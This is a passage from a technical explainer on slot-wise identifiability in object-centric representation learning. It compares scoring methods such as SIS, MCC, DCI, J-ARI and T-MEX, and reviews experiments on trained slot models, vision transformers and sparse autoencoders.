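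Brady and colleagues then used the decoder to correct the encoder in two ways. Replay trains the encoder on recombined codes, as the consistency loss does. Search starts from the encoder's code for a new image x and adjusts that code step by step to reduce the reconstruction error ‖x − f̂(ẑ)‖², without changing the networks. If the decoder draws new combinations correctly and search finds the code with the lowest error, it recovers the code that the definition requires.

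On new backgrounds, a model with replay reached 83.4%, and search raised accuracy further. On new textures, replay was impossible because each slot held a whole animal. Exchanging slots can put a penguin in a desert, but it can't give an elephant the texture of another animal. If no elephant was blue in training, a blue elephant is outside the Cartesian-product extension, so the theorems do not cover it. Search still improved accuracy on textures, which suggests that the decoder could draw some animals that were not in its training data.

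Encoders also improved greatly on new backgrounds when they started from models pre-trained on very large image collections. So the decoder's advantage in these experiments is that it needs less data. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement from pre-training is compositional generalisation, because a large collection may already contain many of the combinations that count as new in the test.

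Further comparisons tested how much the decoder's structure matters. The main decoder was a transformer with the attention penalty described earlier. With replay in both cases, removing the penalty and letting image patches exchange information reduced accuracy on new backgrounds only from 83.4% to 78.5%. So most of the gain did not require an explicit restriction on interactions. Brady and colleagues suggest that training itself may favour suitable decoders.

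The other comparison replaced the slots with a single code vector of the same total size and decoded it with a convolutional network. The two models had similar accuracy on new backgrounds before search, but 750 steps of search helped the slot-based model much more. This is some evidence that slots matter, although the models also used different types of encoder and decoder networks, which may explain part of the gap.

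Inverting a decoder is also slow. With a small encoder and batches of 32 images, a training step took about 55 milliseconds for the encoder alone and 366 with a decoder. Replay added 15,000 steps of about 170 milliseconds each, or roughly 43 minutes. Search has to run again for every new image. At 215 milliseconds a step, 750 steps for a batch of 32 take about 160 seconds, or five seconds per image.

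## How is a learned representation scored against the definition?

The experiments with sprites and animals used a numerical score for each model, because no trained network meets the definition exactly. Most scores require the true latents, so they are usually computed on scenes drawn by a program. A good score would stay the same under changes that the definition allows and drop under those it forbids. The common scores differ widely in how well they do each.

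### The slot identifiability score

Brady and colleagues (2023) designed the slot identifiability score (SIS) to fit their definition. It relies on R², which measures how well one set of numbers predicts another:

R² = 1 − (average squared error of the prediction) / (variance of the target).

A perfect prediction has an R² of 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. If the target is a slot with several numbers, one can average R² over them. The procedure is:

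1. Encode scenes whose true latents are known.
2. For every learned slot j and true slot k, train a nonlinear predictor of z_k from ẑ_j. Record its R² on fresh scenes, and replace any negative value with 0.
3. Match learned slots to true slots one-to-one so that the matched R² values have the largest possible total. The Hungarian algorithm finds this matching without trying every order.
4. From each matched R², subtract the learned slot's highest R² for any true slot that is not its match.
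5. Average the differences over the slots.

In their experiments on synthetic data, Brady and colleagues chose the matching on 6,000 validation samples and computed the score on 5,000 others. For categorical latents, such as an object's shape, they used prediction accuracy instead of R².

In the running example, Code A re-codes each ball inside its own slot, Code B puts the two horizontal positions in one slot and the two vertical ones in the other, and Code C stores sums and differences across the balls. In Code A, slot 1 predicts the blue ball with an R² of 1 and the red ball with an R² of 0, and slot 2 does the reverse, so Code A's SIS is 1 − 0 = 1.

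In Code B, slot 1 determines x1 exactly but contains no information about y1, so its R² for the red ball is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Its R² for the blue ball and both of slot 2's R² values are also 0.5, so the SIS is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

In Code C, slot 1 contains x1 + x2. By symmetry, the best prediction of x1 is half that sum, which leaves an error of (x1 − x2)/2. This error has variance 1/6, half the variance of x1 (1/3), so R² is 0.5. Every other prediction also has an R² of 0.5, so the SIS is again 0.

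### What the subtraction catches

The matched R² tests whether a slot holds all the information about its ball, and the subtracted term tests whether it also holds information about another ball. The subtraction matters most when the code has surplus dimensions. If both slots store all four coordinates, every R² is 1, so the code would look perfect from the matched values alone, but the subtraction brings the SIS down to 0. Without surplus dimensions, if a smooth predictor recovers a ball exactly from its slot, the slot cannot hold information about anything else.

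A single average can hide which requirement failed. Suppose slot 2 holds the blue ball correctly and slot 1 holds (x1, y1, x2). Both matched R² values are 1, but slot 1 also predicts the blue ball with an R² of 0.5, so the SIS is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. If slot 1 instead holds only x1, its matched R² is 0.5 and nothing is subtracted, so the SIS is again 0.75. Reporting the matched and subtracted R² values separately distinguishes the two cases.

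The subtracted term does not detect all mixing. For example, in the code that rotates the red ball's position by x2 radians, slot 1 alone carries no information about the blue ball if the red ball's position follows a bell curve that spreads equally in all directions. The subtracted term is then 0. The unknown rotation makes the red ball harder to predict, so its matched R² falls to sin²(1), or about 0.71, and the SIS is 0.85. If the angle is only x2/10, the SIS is 0.998, although the code still fails the definition. A score near 1 therefore does not guarantee that each slot depends on a single ball.

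### When the slots depend on one another

The subtraction can penalise a correct model when the true slots are dependent. On the L-shaped support, where the two balls are never both in the upper half, the red ball's true height predicts the blue ball's height with an R² of 2/11. A model that recovers both heights exactly therefore gets an SIS of only 9/11, or about 0.82. For dependent slots, Brady and colleagues report the matched R² alone, which doesn't measure whether a slot also holds information about other objects.

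### One matching or one per image

The procedure above uses a single matching for all scenes, so it fails for image models such as Slot Attention, whose slots have no fixed order. For these models, Brady and colleagues trained a network to predict the true slots and, at every training step, chose the matching with the smallest error for each image. They trained a second network on the second-best matching to get the term to subtract.

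Choosing the pairing separately for each image raises the predictor's score. Suppose each ball has only a height, uniform between −1 and 1, and a predictor always outputs −1/3 for one ball and 1/3 for the other. If the pairing always matches the lower output to the lower ball, the average squared error is 2/9 against a variance of 1/3, so R² is 1/3 even though the predictor ignores the code.

To correct for such effects, Brady and colleagues run the second-best procedure on the true slots themselves. The result, b, is the value that even a perfect code would get. With S1 for the matched score and S2 for the second-best one, the corrected score is

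SIS = (S1 − b)/(1 − b) − max((S2 − b)/(1 − b), 0).

For example, if S1 = 0.9, S2 = 0.4 and b = 0.25, the corrected score is 0.87 − 0.20 = 0.67. The same correction would fix the score on the L-shaped support, where b would be 2/11 and a perfect code would score 1. Brady and colleagues apply it only to images.

### Scores that allow other changes

The latent matching score, which Lachapelle and colleagues (2023) use in their two-ball experiment, averages the matched scores without subtracting anything, so it tests only whether each slot fully encodes its ball. With the slots as given, Code A scores 1 and Codes B and C score 0.5. Lachapelle and colleagues regroup the numbers for decoders without built-in slots. If regrouping is allowed, Code B's score rises to 1, because sorting its four numbers by ball restores the right slots. Code C scores 0.5 under every grouping.

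When each slot holds a single number and the matched score is an absolute correlation, the latent matching score becomes the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). For d latents and d learned numbers it is

MCC = (1/d) max_π Σ_i |corr(z_i, ẑ_π(i))|.

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is 1 only if each learned number is a rescaled and shifted copy of one latent. The rank (Spearman) correlation is also 1 if each learned number is a function of one latent that always rises or always falls. In Code A, the correlations are 1 for 2x1, 0.99 for y1³ + y1, and 0.71 for each of x2 + y2 and x2 − y2, averaging 0.85 overall. Code B scores 1. In Code C every correlation is 1/√2, so the MCC is 0.71.

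A linear probe predicts each true latent with a fitted weighted sum of all the numbers in the code. Its R² is 1 for Codes B and C, which both meet the affine standard, and 0.99 for Code A, because no weighted sum undoes the cubic exactly. The DCI disentanglement score measures whether each learned number helps to predict only one latent.

| Score | What earns a perfect score | Code A | Code B | Code C |
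|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | each slot predicts one ball fully and the other not at all | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent matching score, slots as given | each slot predicts its ball fully | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MCC | each number is a rescaled copy of one coordinate | 0.85 | 1 | 0.71 |
| DCI disentanglement | each number helps to predict only one coordinate | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| R² of a linear probe | weighted sums of the code recover every coordinate | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |

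Each score tests for one class of allowed maps. The MCC allows permutation and rescaling, and the linear probe allows affine maps, so neither can be used to determine whether a code meets the slot-wise definition. Code A's MCC of 0.85 is correct, but it measures a property that the definition does not require. A researcher therefore has to decide which maps to allow before choosing a score.

### Scores based on pixels

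Researchers have mostly scored object-centric models on segmentation, the division of an image's pixels among the objects. The usual score is the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which compares the true grouping of pixels by object with the model's grouping, typically made by assigning each pixel to the slot with the largest attention weight. The ARI counts the pairs of pixels that are together in both groupings or apart in both, then rescales the count so that 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement.

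Brady and colleagues (2024) argue that attention weights make models hard to compare, so they use the decoder's Jacobian instead. For each pixel, they add up the absolute derivatives with respect to the numbers in each slot and assign the pixel to the slot with the largest total. The J-ARI is the ARI of this grouping. It does not show whether other slots also affect the pixel, so they add the Jacobian interaction score (JIS), which is the largest normalised total at each pixel, averaged over all pixels. The JIS is 1 when each pixel depends on only one slot.

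On the balls' pixels, Code A scores 1 on both measures. Under Code B, pixels near the left and right edges of a ball respond mostly to slot 1, and those near the top and bottom mostly to slot 2. The grouping therefore cuts both balls into the same pattern of quarters, which gives a J-ARI of about 0. If the normalised totals add up to 1, the JIS is about 0.72. Under Code C, the two slots tie at every pixel, so the JIS is 0.5. The J-ARI is about 0 whether ties go to a random slot or always to the same one.

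Researchers need both measures. A decoder that draws both balls from slot 1 has a JIS of 1 because only one slot affects each pixel, but its J-ARI is 0. When the code has no surplus dimensions and reconstruction is perfect, scores of 1 on both imply that each slot responds to one ball. This follows from the last step in the proof of the theorem on compositional decoders. Researchers can compute both measures without the true latents, using only the outlines of the objects for the J-ARI and no labels for the JIS.

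Segmentation scores measure which slot draws which pixels, but not what else the slot contains. If slot 1 holds (x1, y1, x2) and the decoder ignores the last number, the J-ARI and JIS are both perfect while the SIS is 0.75. Brady and colleagues (2023) found some evidence of such surplus information in common object-centric models. A slot can also attend to the right pixels but fail to record the ball's brightness. And because the ARI ignores slot labels, a model can put the red ball in slot 1 in one picture and slot 2 in the next without lowering its score.

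When objects in a scene reflect one another, some pixels must depend on two slots, so a correct decoder should have a JIS below 1. Brady and colleagues (2024) therefore aim for the highest JIS that still allows accurate reconstruction, which means there is no fixed score to compare a model with.

### Four tests of the scores themselves

Joshi and colleagues surveyed 62 conference and journal papers from 2020 to 2025 on nonlinear independent component analysis and causal representation learning, which recovers hidden variables that may cause one another. Of these, 25 relied on the MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI. To find out when these scores are misleading, they generated latents at random and applied known maps to them in place of trained encoders, so any error came from the score rather than from training. By default, they used five latents, 1,000 samples and five random seeds. They did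 not include the SIS.

**Correlated latents.** The MCC of linearly mixed codes rose to as much as 0.97 as the correlation between the latents increased, although the mixing stayed the same. A small example shows why. Suppose two latents have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the code stores z1 + εz2 and εz1 + z2, with ε between 0 and 1. Each learned number then has a correlation with its match of

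(1 + ερ)/√(1 + ε² + 2ερ).

For ε = 1/2, the MCC is 0.89 when the latents are uncorrelated and 0.99 when ρ = 0.9. It is lowest at ρ = −ε and approaches 1 as ρ nears either 1 or −1. If both learned numbers store z1 + z2, the difference between the latents cannot be recovered from the code, yet the MCC is 0.97 at ρ = 0.9.

Joshi and colleagues state as a general result that the MCC approaches 1 under linear mixing as correlation increases, but their derivation covers a symmetric mixture, and Code C is an exception. As x1 and x2 become more similar, x1 + x2 correlates better with each of them and x1 − x2 correlates worse. If the balls' horizontal positions have a correlation of 0.9, and so do their vertical positions, the MCC of Code C falls from 0.71 to 0.60. Correlation can therefore raise or lower the score, depending on the code.

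The DCI disentanglement score had the opposite problem of dropping close to zero for even moderate mixing, which makes it hard to tell a code that keeps all the information from one that keeps none.

An encoder that keeps only one of ten independent latents gets an MCC of 1, because its one learned number has a perfect match and the nine lost latents do not enter the average. The average R² over all ten is about 0.1, which correctly reflects the loss. For DCI, Joshi and colleagues prove that the disentanglement score also tends to 1, because latents that no learned number predicts have no weight in the average. In their summary, they likewise report a perfect score with nine of ten latents lost, but in their detailed results they describe a score that declines steadily as latents disappear.

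The discrepancy may come from how the importances are scaled. If the importances for each latent must add up to 1, as in the version of DCI described earlier, the one surviving number gets full importance for all ten latents, so its score is 0. The SIS does not have this weakness in the running example, where a model that stores only the red ball has matched values of 1 and 0 and therefore an SIS of 0.5.

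An encoder loses no information by dropping a latent that the others determine. When one latent was the cube of another, R² and DCI correctly stayed near 1 after the encoder dropped it. When one latent depended on two others together, as voltage depends on current and resistance, none of the scores reflected that the omission was harmless.

Joshi and colleagues also tested codes with more learned numbers than latents, and found that the DCI disentanglement score can be too high and the MCC too low. When the code mixed all the latents linearly, the DCI score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 learned numbers per latent to about 0.80 with ten, although the mixing was no less complete. When the code spread each latent over several numbers, such as its sine and cosine, the MCC fell from about 0.85 with two numbers per latent to about 0.65 with ten, although each latent remained fully recoverable from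 its own numbers. Slot-wise scores avoid the MCC's problem because their predictors use all the numbers in a slot together.

A code of pure noise should score 0, but with few samples it scores higher because some noise correlates with each latent by chance, and the matching step selects the strongest of these correlations. For m learned numbers and n samples, Joshi and colleagues estimate that a random code's mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is at least about √(2 ln m / n). They observed higher scores, about 0.3 when m/n was 0.1 and 0.83 when it was 0.5. They advise against trusting the MCC when m/n exceeds 0.1.

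Their formula suggests that this ratio is a poor guide for large codes, because the estimate depends on the logarithm of m. With ten learned numbers and 20 samples, the estimate is 0.48. With 4,096 numbers and 8,192 samples, the ratio is the same but the estimate is 0.05. They also recommend computing every score on a random code of the same size and reporting it alongside the real score, which avoids the need for a threshold.

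R² on fresh data stayed near 0 for random codes and was largely unaffected by correlation, and Joshi and colleagues recommend it when latents are correlated. This score is more robust but establishes less, because a linear probe also gives Code C an R² of 1. A high R² shows that the code kept the information, but not that its slots are separate.

Scores based on mutual information also had problems. The mutual information gap compares the two learned numbers that share the most information with a latent. For a perfect code with at least five latents, this gap fell from about 0.8 to about 0.2 as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.99.

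### Testing each slot with the other latents held fixed

These difficulties arise partly because the scores ask what a slot predicts. Under dependence, a slot that holds only the red ball still predicts the blue one. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, ask instead whether a slot still varies with the blue ball once the red ball's position is fixed. Their score, T-MEX (test-based measurement exclusivity), works as follows:

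1. Make a table V with one row per learned slot and one column per true latent variable. Enter 1 where the slot should depend on the variable, and 0 elsewhere.
2. For each entry, run a statistical test of whether the slot is independent of that variable, given all the other true variables.
3. Make a second table with 1 wherever the test rejects independence and 0 elsewhere.
4. Count the entries in which the tables differ.

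The best possible count is zero, though a perfect code may not always reach it. If the test wrongly rejects independence 5% of the time and never misses a real dependence, a perfect code with two zeros in V has an expected count of at most 0.1.

Yao and colleagues tested the score in a simulation with three hidden variables that depend on one another, where the learned code was meant to capture only the first. They compared a well-trained code with a version corrupted by mixing in the other two variables, using 50 data sets of 4,096 samples each.

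| Code | T-MEX (lower is better) | R² for variable 1 | R² for variable 2 | R² for variable 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Corrupted | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The well-trained code predicted the two unwanted variables better than the corrupted code did, even though the corrupted code contained them. Subtracting the highest unwanted R² from the wanted one, as the SIS does, would give 0.20 for the well-trained code and 0.28 for the corrupted one, wrongly ranking the corrupted code higher. T-MEX ranked them correctly. Yao and colleagues also argue, mistakenly, that the MCC is 1 for any linear mixture of two latents; it is 0.71 for Code C.

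One can apply T-MEX to the two balls by treating each ball as one variable. The slots can come in any order, so one would compute the count for both matchings of slots to balls and keep the smaller. With enough samples, Code A would have a count near 0, while Codes B and C would each have 2, because each of their slots depends on both balls. The code that rotates the red ball by x2 radians would have 1, since slot 1 still changes with x2 when the red ball does not move. On the L-shaped support, a perfect code would have a count near 0.

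Each T-MEX entry is either 0 or 1, so a tiny leak between slots counts as much as complete mixing if there are enough samples to detect it. With too few samples, the test may miss a large leak. In the comparison by Joshi and colleagues, correlation between the latents did not affect a perfect encoder's T-MEX score, but they could not compute the score with 50 samples. T-MEX also cannot detect mixing between balls that always move together, because fixing one fixes the other.

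Most importantly for slots, T-MEX tests only whether a slot depends on the right variable, not whether it keeps all the information about that variable. A slot that stores x1 and discards y1 depends on the red ball alone, so its T-MEX count is near 0. The matched R² for that slot is only 0.5, which would reveal the loss. Reporting both numbers would test both requirements of the definition, even when the objects in a scene depend on one another.

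## What do the scores show about trained models?

The first measurements, from 2023 and 2024, are now dated because they cover small networks trained on computer-generated data. They are still the closest tests of the theorems, because the researchers controlled how most of the data was produced.

### Data that meet the assumptions

Brady and colleagues (2023) first tested their theorem on lists of numbers instead of images. They drew the latents for two, three or five slots from a normal distribution, with three latents per slot. The same small random network turned each slot's latents into 20 numbers, and these outputs were joined end to end to form the observation. Each number in the observation depends on only one slot, so the generator is compositional. A slot is also very unlikely to split into two independent parts, because the random network maps its three latents to 20 outputs.

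The experiments used autoencoders with three learned numbers per slot. The training loss was the reconstruction error plus λ times the compositional contrast, which penalises outputs that respond to more than one slot. Training with six values of λ (including zero), three slot counts and ten random starts for each combination gave 180 models.

Models with low reconstruction error and low contrast had a high slot identifiability score (SIS), while those with high contrast scored lower. The theorem covers only losses of exactly zero, but in the experiment small losses were enough for a high score on this kind of data. The plotted results include a score from every fourth pass through the training data, so many points come from the same run and are not independent evidence.

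The pattern was similar when the latents depended on one another. For those runs the researchers reported only the matched R², which is enough because the slots have no extra numbers.

### What spare numbers hold

The same paper examined three existing types of model on 100,000 images of two to four simple shapes, some of them overlapping. Each shape had a position, a size, a colour and a type. The models were Slot Attention, MONet (which learns a mask for each object and encodes the masked regions separately) and an autoencoder that decodes each slot separately and adds the results. The paper calls this autoencoder additive, but its decoder rescales the slots' masks, as the standard Slot Attention decoder does, so it is not strictly additive.

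The contrast fell during training in all three models, although none was trained to reduce it. Across the models, the SIS generally rose as the contrast and the reconstruction error fell. This is a correlation between finished models, but it suggests that the theory applies at least partly to networks that nobody designed around it.

One part of the score did not follow the theory. Each model had four slots of 16 numbers, 64 in total, for scenes with at most 20 latents. In all three types of model, slots carried some information about a second object even when they predicted their own object well. This extra information was only weakly related to the contrast and the reconstruction error.

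Neither loss penalises surplus information that the decoder ignores, so training may not remove it. In the earlier example, both losses can be zero even though slot 1 holds (x1, y1, x2), because the decoder ignores x2. Brady and colleagues suggest that this happened in their models, but their score shows only that a separate network could extract the surplus information from the slot. They did not test whether the decoder ignored it.

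If the decoder does ignore the surplus, image editing still works, because moving the slot into another scene brings only the red ball. But the surplus can mislead a second network that reads the slots, which might learn to find the blue ball's position in the red ball's slot and would then fail on recombined scenes. This model would satisfy the definition by Matthes and colleagues, which constrains only the decoder, since the picture is still right when the third number is set to zero. It would fail the condition on the encoder, because slot 1 changes when only the blue ball moves.

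### Correct grouping without separation

Brady and colleagues (2024) tested their capacity penalty (on surplus dimensions of the code) and interaction penalty (on pixels that attend to several slots). They used sprite images and CLEVR6, a set of computer-generated scenes with two to six solid objects that cast shadows and reflect one another. They compared encoders and decoders with and without Slot Attention. One decoder, the spatial broadcast decoder, draws each slot separately and combines the results through masks.

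The J-ARI measures how well a model groups pixels into objects, and the JIS measures the extent to which a single slot controls each pixel. The table gives averages over three random starts, in per cent.

| Encoder | Decoder | Penalties | Sprites J-ARI | Sprites JIS | CLEVR6 J-ARI | CLEVR6 JIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | Spatial broadcast | none | 89.2 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 95.3 |
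| Slot Attention | Transformer | none | 90.1 | 73.6 | 95.4 | 63.1 |
| Transformer | Transformer | none | 80.5 | 57.0 | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| Transformer | Transformer | interaction | 82.8 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
| Transformer | Transformer | capacity | 92.6 | 92.8 | 96.6 | 80.3 |
| Transformer | Transformer | both | 93.6 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.8 |

On sprites, the two penalties together raised the plain Transformer model's JIS from 57.0 to 95.0, and the capacity penalty alone raised it to 92.8. The interaction penalty alone helped less on sprites, and on CLEVR6 it lowered the J-ARI from 92.7 to 79.2, with a standard deviation of 10.4 between runs. These results fit the theory, whose proofs assume that the code has no surplus dimensions. The capacity penalty also sometimes reduced interaction between slots as a side effect.

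One score is not enough to evaluate a trained model. For example, Slot Attention with a Transformer decoder groups the pixels almost perfectly on CLEVR6 (95.4), but the most influential slot has on average only 63.1% of the influence on a pixel. The remaining 37% comes from slots that mostly represent other objects or the background, so changing one slot could visibly alter several objects even though a picture of the grouping would look right.

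Reflections account for some of this sharing. The spatial broadcast decoder has the highest JIS on CLEVR6, 95.3, partly because it fails to draw the reflections. But the model with both penalties draws them and reaches 83.8, so a model can draw reflections and still score well above 63.1. The 73.6 on sprites has no similar explanation, because objects there rarely overlap.

Differences in JIS need some caution because the score depends on the scale of each slot. Suppose a pixel changes at rate 2 with slot 1 and at rate 1 with slot 2, so slot 1 has a two-thirds share of the influence. If the model stored slot 2 at a tenth of its scale, the second rate would be 10, and the pixel would count as slot 2's with a share of 0.83. The definition allows this rescaling, and only a share of exactly 1 is unaffected by it. The penalties may change the scale of the code, which could account for part of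 the differences in the table.

### Agreement between training runs

Often nobody has recorded the true latents, as was the case when Kori and colleagues tested their probabilistic version of Slot Attention. They instead trained the same model from several random starts, matched the slots of two runs, fitted an affine map between the matched slots, and averaged the resulting correlations. Their theorem predicts that the runs agree up to such a map.

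Five runs on two-dimensional synthetic data made to fit the theorem learned the same distribution up to rotations, shifts, skews and flips, with a correlation of 0.93. Agreement was much weaker on images. On CLEVR scenes, ordinary Slot Attention scored 0.56 and the best variant of the new method scored 0.66. With a Transformer decoder, the new method reached 0.73 and an R² of 0.55, so about half of the variance in one run's slots was predictable from another's. On images of simple rooms, the best scores were 0.66 for the ordinary method and 0.71 for the new one.

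The theorem does not require an additive decoder, but the new method's results without one are mixed. It scored 0.56 on CLEVR, against 0.23 for ordinary Slot Attention. On the room images it scored 0.44, slightly below ordinary Slot Attention's 0.48.

A low score in this test does not prove that the slots are mixed, because the test allows only affine maps within a slot. If one run stored a ball's height as y and another as y³ + y, both could be correct, but the correlation would be below 1. A flexible predictor from slot to slot would be a fairer test of the definition.

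### Additive decoders on harder images

By 2025 the comparison had moved to richer scenes. In *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, Jung, Lee and Hong (2025) compared their own method with a version of Wiedemer and colleagues' approach, which uses an additive decoder. They tested that version with an ordinary encoder and with Slot Attention. The data sets included CLEVR and a variant of it in which each picture also had one of four artistic styles.

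A separate network predicted each object's properties from its slot. To test style, the researchers took 1,000 pairs of pictures with the same objects in different styles, swapped the style part of the code, and checked whether the new picture had the intended style. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Shape | Colour | Material | Shape, styled scenes | Colour, styled scenes | Style transferred |
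|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive decoder, ordinary encoder | 33.9 | 15.2 | 51.9 | 34.2 | 13.5 | 23.3 |
| Additive decoder, Slot Attention | 82.9 | 93.1 | 91.8 | 36.0 | 21.0 | 23.3 |
| Jung and colleagues | 87.0 | 93.9 | 94.8 | 83.6 | 90.5 | 96.5 |

On CLEVR, the model with an additive decoder and an ordinary encoder did little better than guessing among the three shapes, eight colours and two materials. In the two-ball experiment, however, an additive decoder separated the balls in most runs without Slot Attention. These results are consistent because the theorem's assumptions fail on CLEVR, so it doesn't guarantee separation there. CLEVR scenes contain shadows, reflections and overlapping objects, which an additive decoder cannot draw exactly, and the model had 11 slots for scenes with fewer objects.

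Slot Attention restored object separation on CLEVR, but not on the styled scenes. Style affects every pixel, and the model could neither isolate it nor keep the objects' properties readable. On images that vary in six attributes, such as colours and shape, the additive decoder had a disentanglement score of 0.031, compared with 0.837 for the new method.

Jung and colleagues use an unrestricted decoder and put the assumption into the training procedure. They swap parts of two images' codes and train the encoder so that the mixed code decodes to a realistic image, which encodes back to the same code. Any slot may replace any other when slots represent objects, but when they represent attributes, a slot may replace only the slot with the same number, so that a face never gets two noses. Using the object rule for attributes cut the disentanglement score from 0.887 to 0.127, and using the attribute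 rule for objects cut shape accuracy from 87.0% to 65.2%.

The method therefore requires knowing in advance what kind of factor to look for, and it comes with no guarantee. Predicting properties also cannot show whether a slot contains information about other objects.

### Pretrained models without slots

Large pretrained vision models usually have no slots. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and computes a list of numbers for each one. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained a simple probe on pairs of patches from labelled photographs to test whether these lists record which patches belong to the same object.

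Always answering "different objects" is right 72.6% of the time. With DINOv2, a model that learns to match differently distorted versions of the same image, the probe reached 90.2%, which is about 64% fewer errors. It reached 82.9% with CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and only 76.3% with MAE, which learns to fill in hidden patches. Removing the same-object signal from the activations worsened the model's performance on later tasks, which suggests that the model uses the signal.

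This shows that the information is present, which is much weaker than slot-wise disentanglement (a linear probe also gives Code C a perfect score). The definition depends on where the information is, and a list of numbers per patch doesn't specify which numbers make up an object's slot.

The 90% average also hides a decline with distance. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the probe is steadily less likely to link two patches of one object the farther apart they are, until the probability levels off above zero. The signal is weaker on large objects, separates two objects of the same class less reliably than objects of different classes, and groups parts with wholes. Occlusion made no difference once object size was held constant. The results held for DINO and CLIP models and on two sets of photographs. A slot would cover a whole object regardless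 of its size, so these models seem to have learned something more like local coherence than a set of slots.

### Do autoencoders find the same features twice?

In language models, researchers often look for separate parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a sum of a few features from a very large learned list. The true features are unknown, so agreement between runs is one of the few available checks.

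Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. TopK autoencoders, a common recent type, agreed less across runs than an older type. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of what the model actually uses.

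Individual features may be the wrong unit to compare. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features that recur across runs carry most of the signal needed for reconstruction and prediction. In a synthetic model with known features, they showed that when a true feature occupies several dimensions, different runs can recover the same subspace but represent it with different features.

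The slot-wise definition allows a model to reparametrise an object within its slot, as when Code A stores the blue ball as x2 + y2 and x2 − y2. Code A would fail a test that compares single features with x2 and y2, but pass one that compares groups of features. But the second test requires someone to decide first which features form a group.

Large codes also make chance matches likely. Joshi and colleagues' estimate for codes of pure noise implies that searching 131,000 features for the one that best tracks a concept in 300 labelled examples would find a correlation of about 0.28 by chance.

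### Which parts of the definition can be tested without the true latents?

The SIS requires the true slots, so nobody can compute it on ordinary photographs. Researchers can still compare training runs. If the runs disagree, at least one has failed to recover the slots, but agreement doesn't prove that they succeeded. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model's activations can also agree on a pattern that mixes several things in the world.

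Interventions test the decoder more directly. In the scene (0.5, −0.5, 0.2, 0.6), Code C stores (0.7, 0.1) in slot 1 and (0.3, −1.1) in slot 2. Replacing slot 2 with (0, 0) makes the decoder place both balls at (0.35, 0.05) within their halves. Both balls have moved, so the slots are mixed. With Code A, replacing one slot moves one ball and leaves the other in place. A person can see this difference without knowing any coordinates. Jung and colleagues ran a test of this kind by moving single slots between pictures, and they showed examples in which only one object changed.

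Intervening on the code misses information that the decoder ignores. One can find this information by moving one object in the scene and checking which slots change between photographs taken before and after. If slot 1 holds (x1, y1, x2), moving only the blue ball changes it. The test requires knowing that only one object moved, but not where it was. It also works for an encoder without a decoder, once someone specifies which of its numbers form each slot.

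Experiments cannot establish other parts of the definition. The match must hold for every possible scene, and an experiment can cover only some of them. Outlines drawn by people group pixels into objects but do not list each object's latents, so they cannot show that a slot encodes all of those latents with a smooth, invertible map. The guarantees also require the process that produced the images to be compositional or additive, which cannot be checked directly for photographs because that process is unknown.
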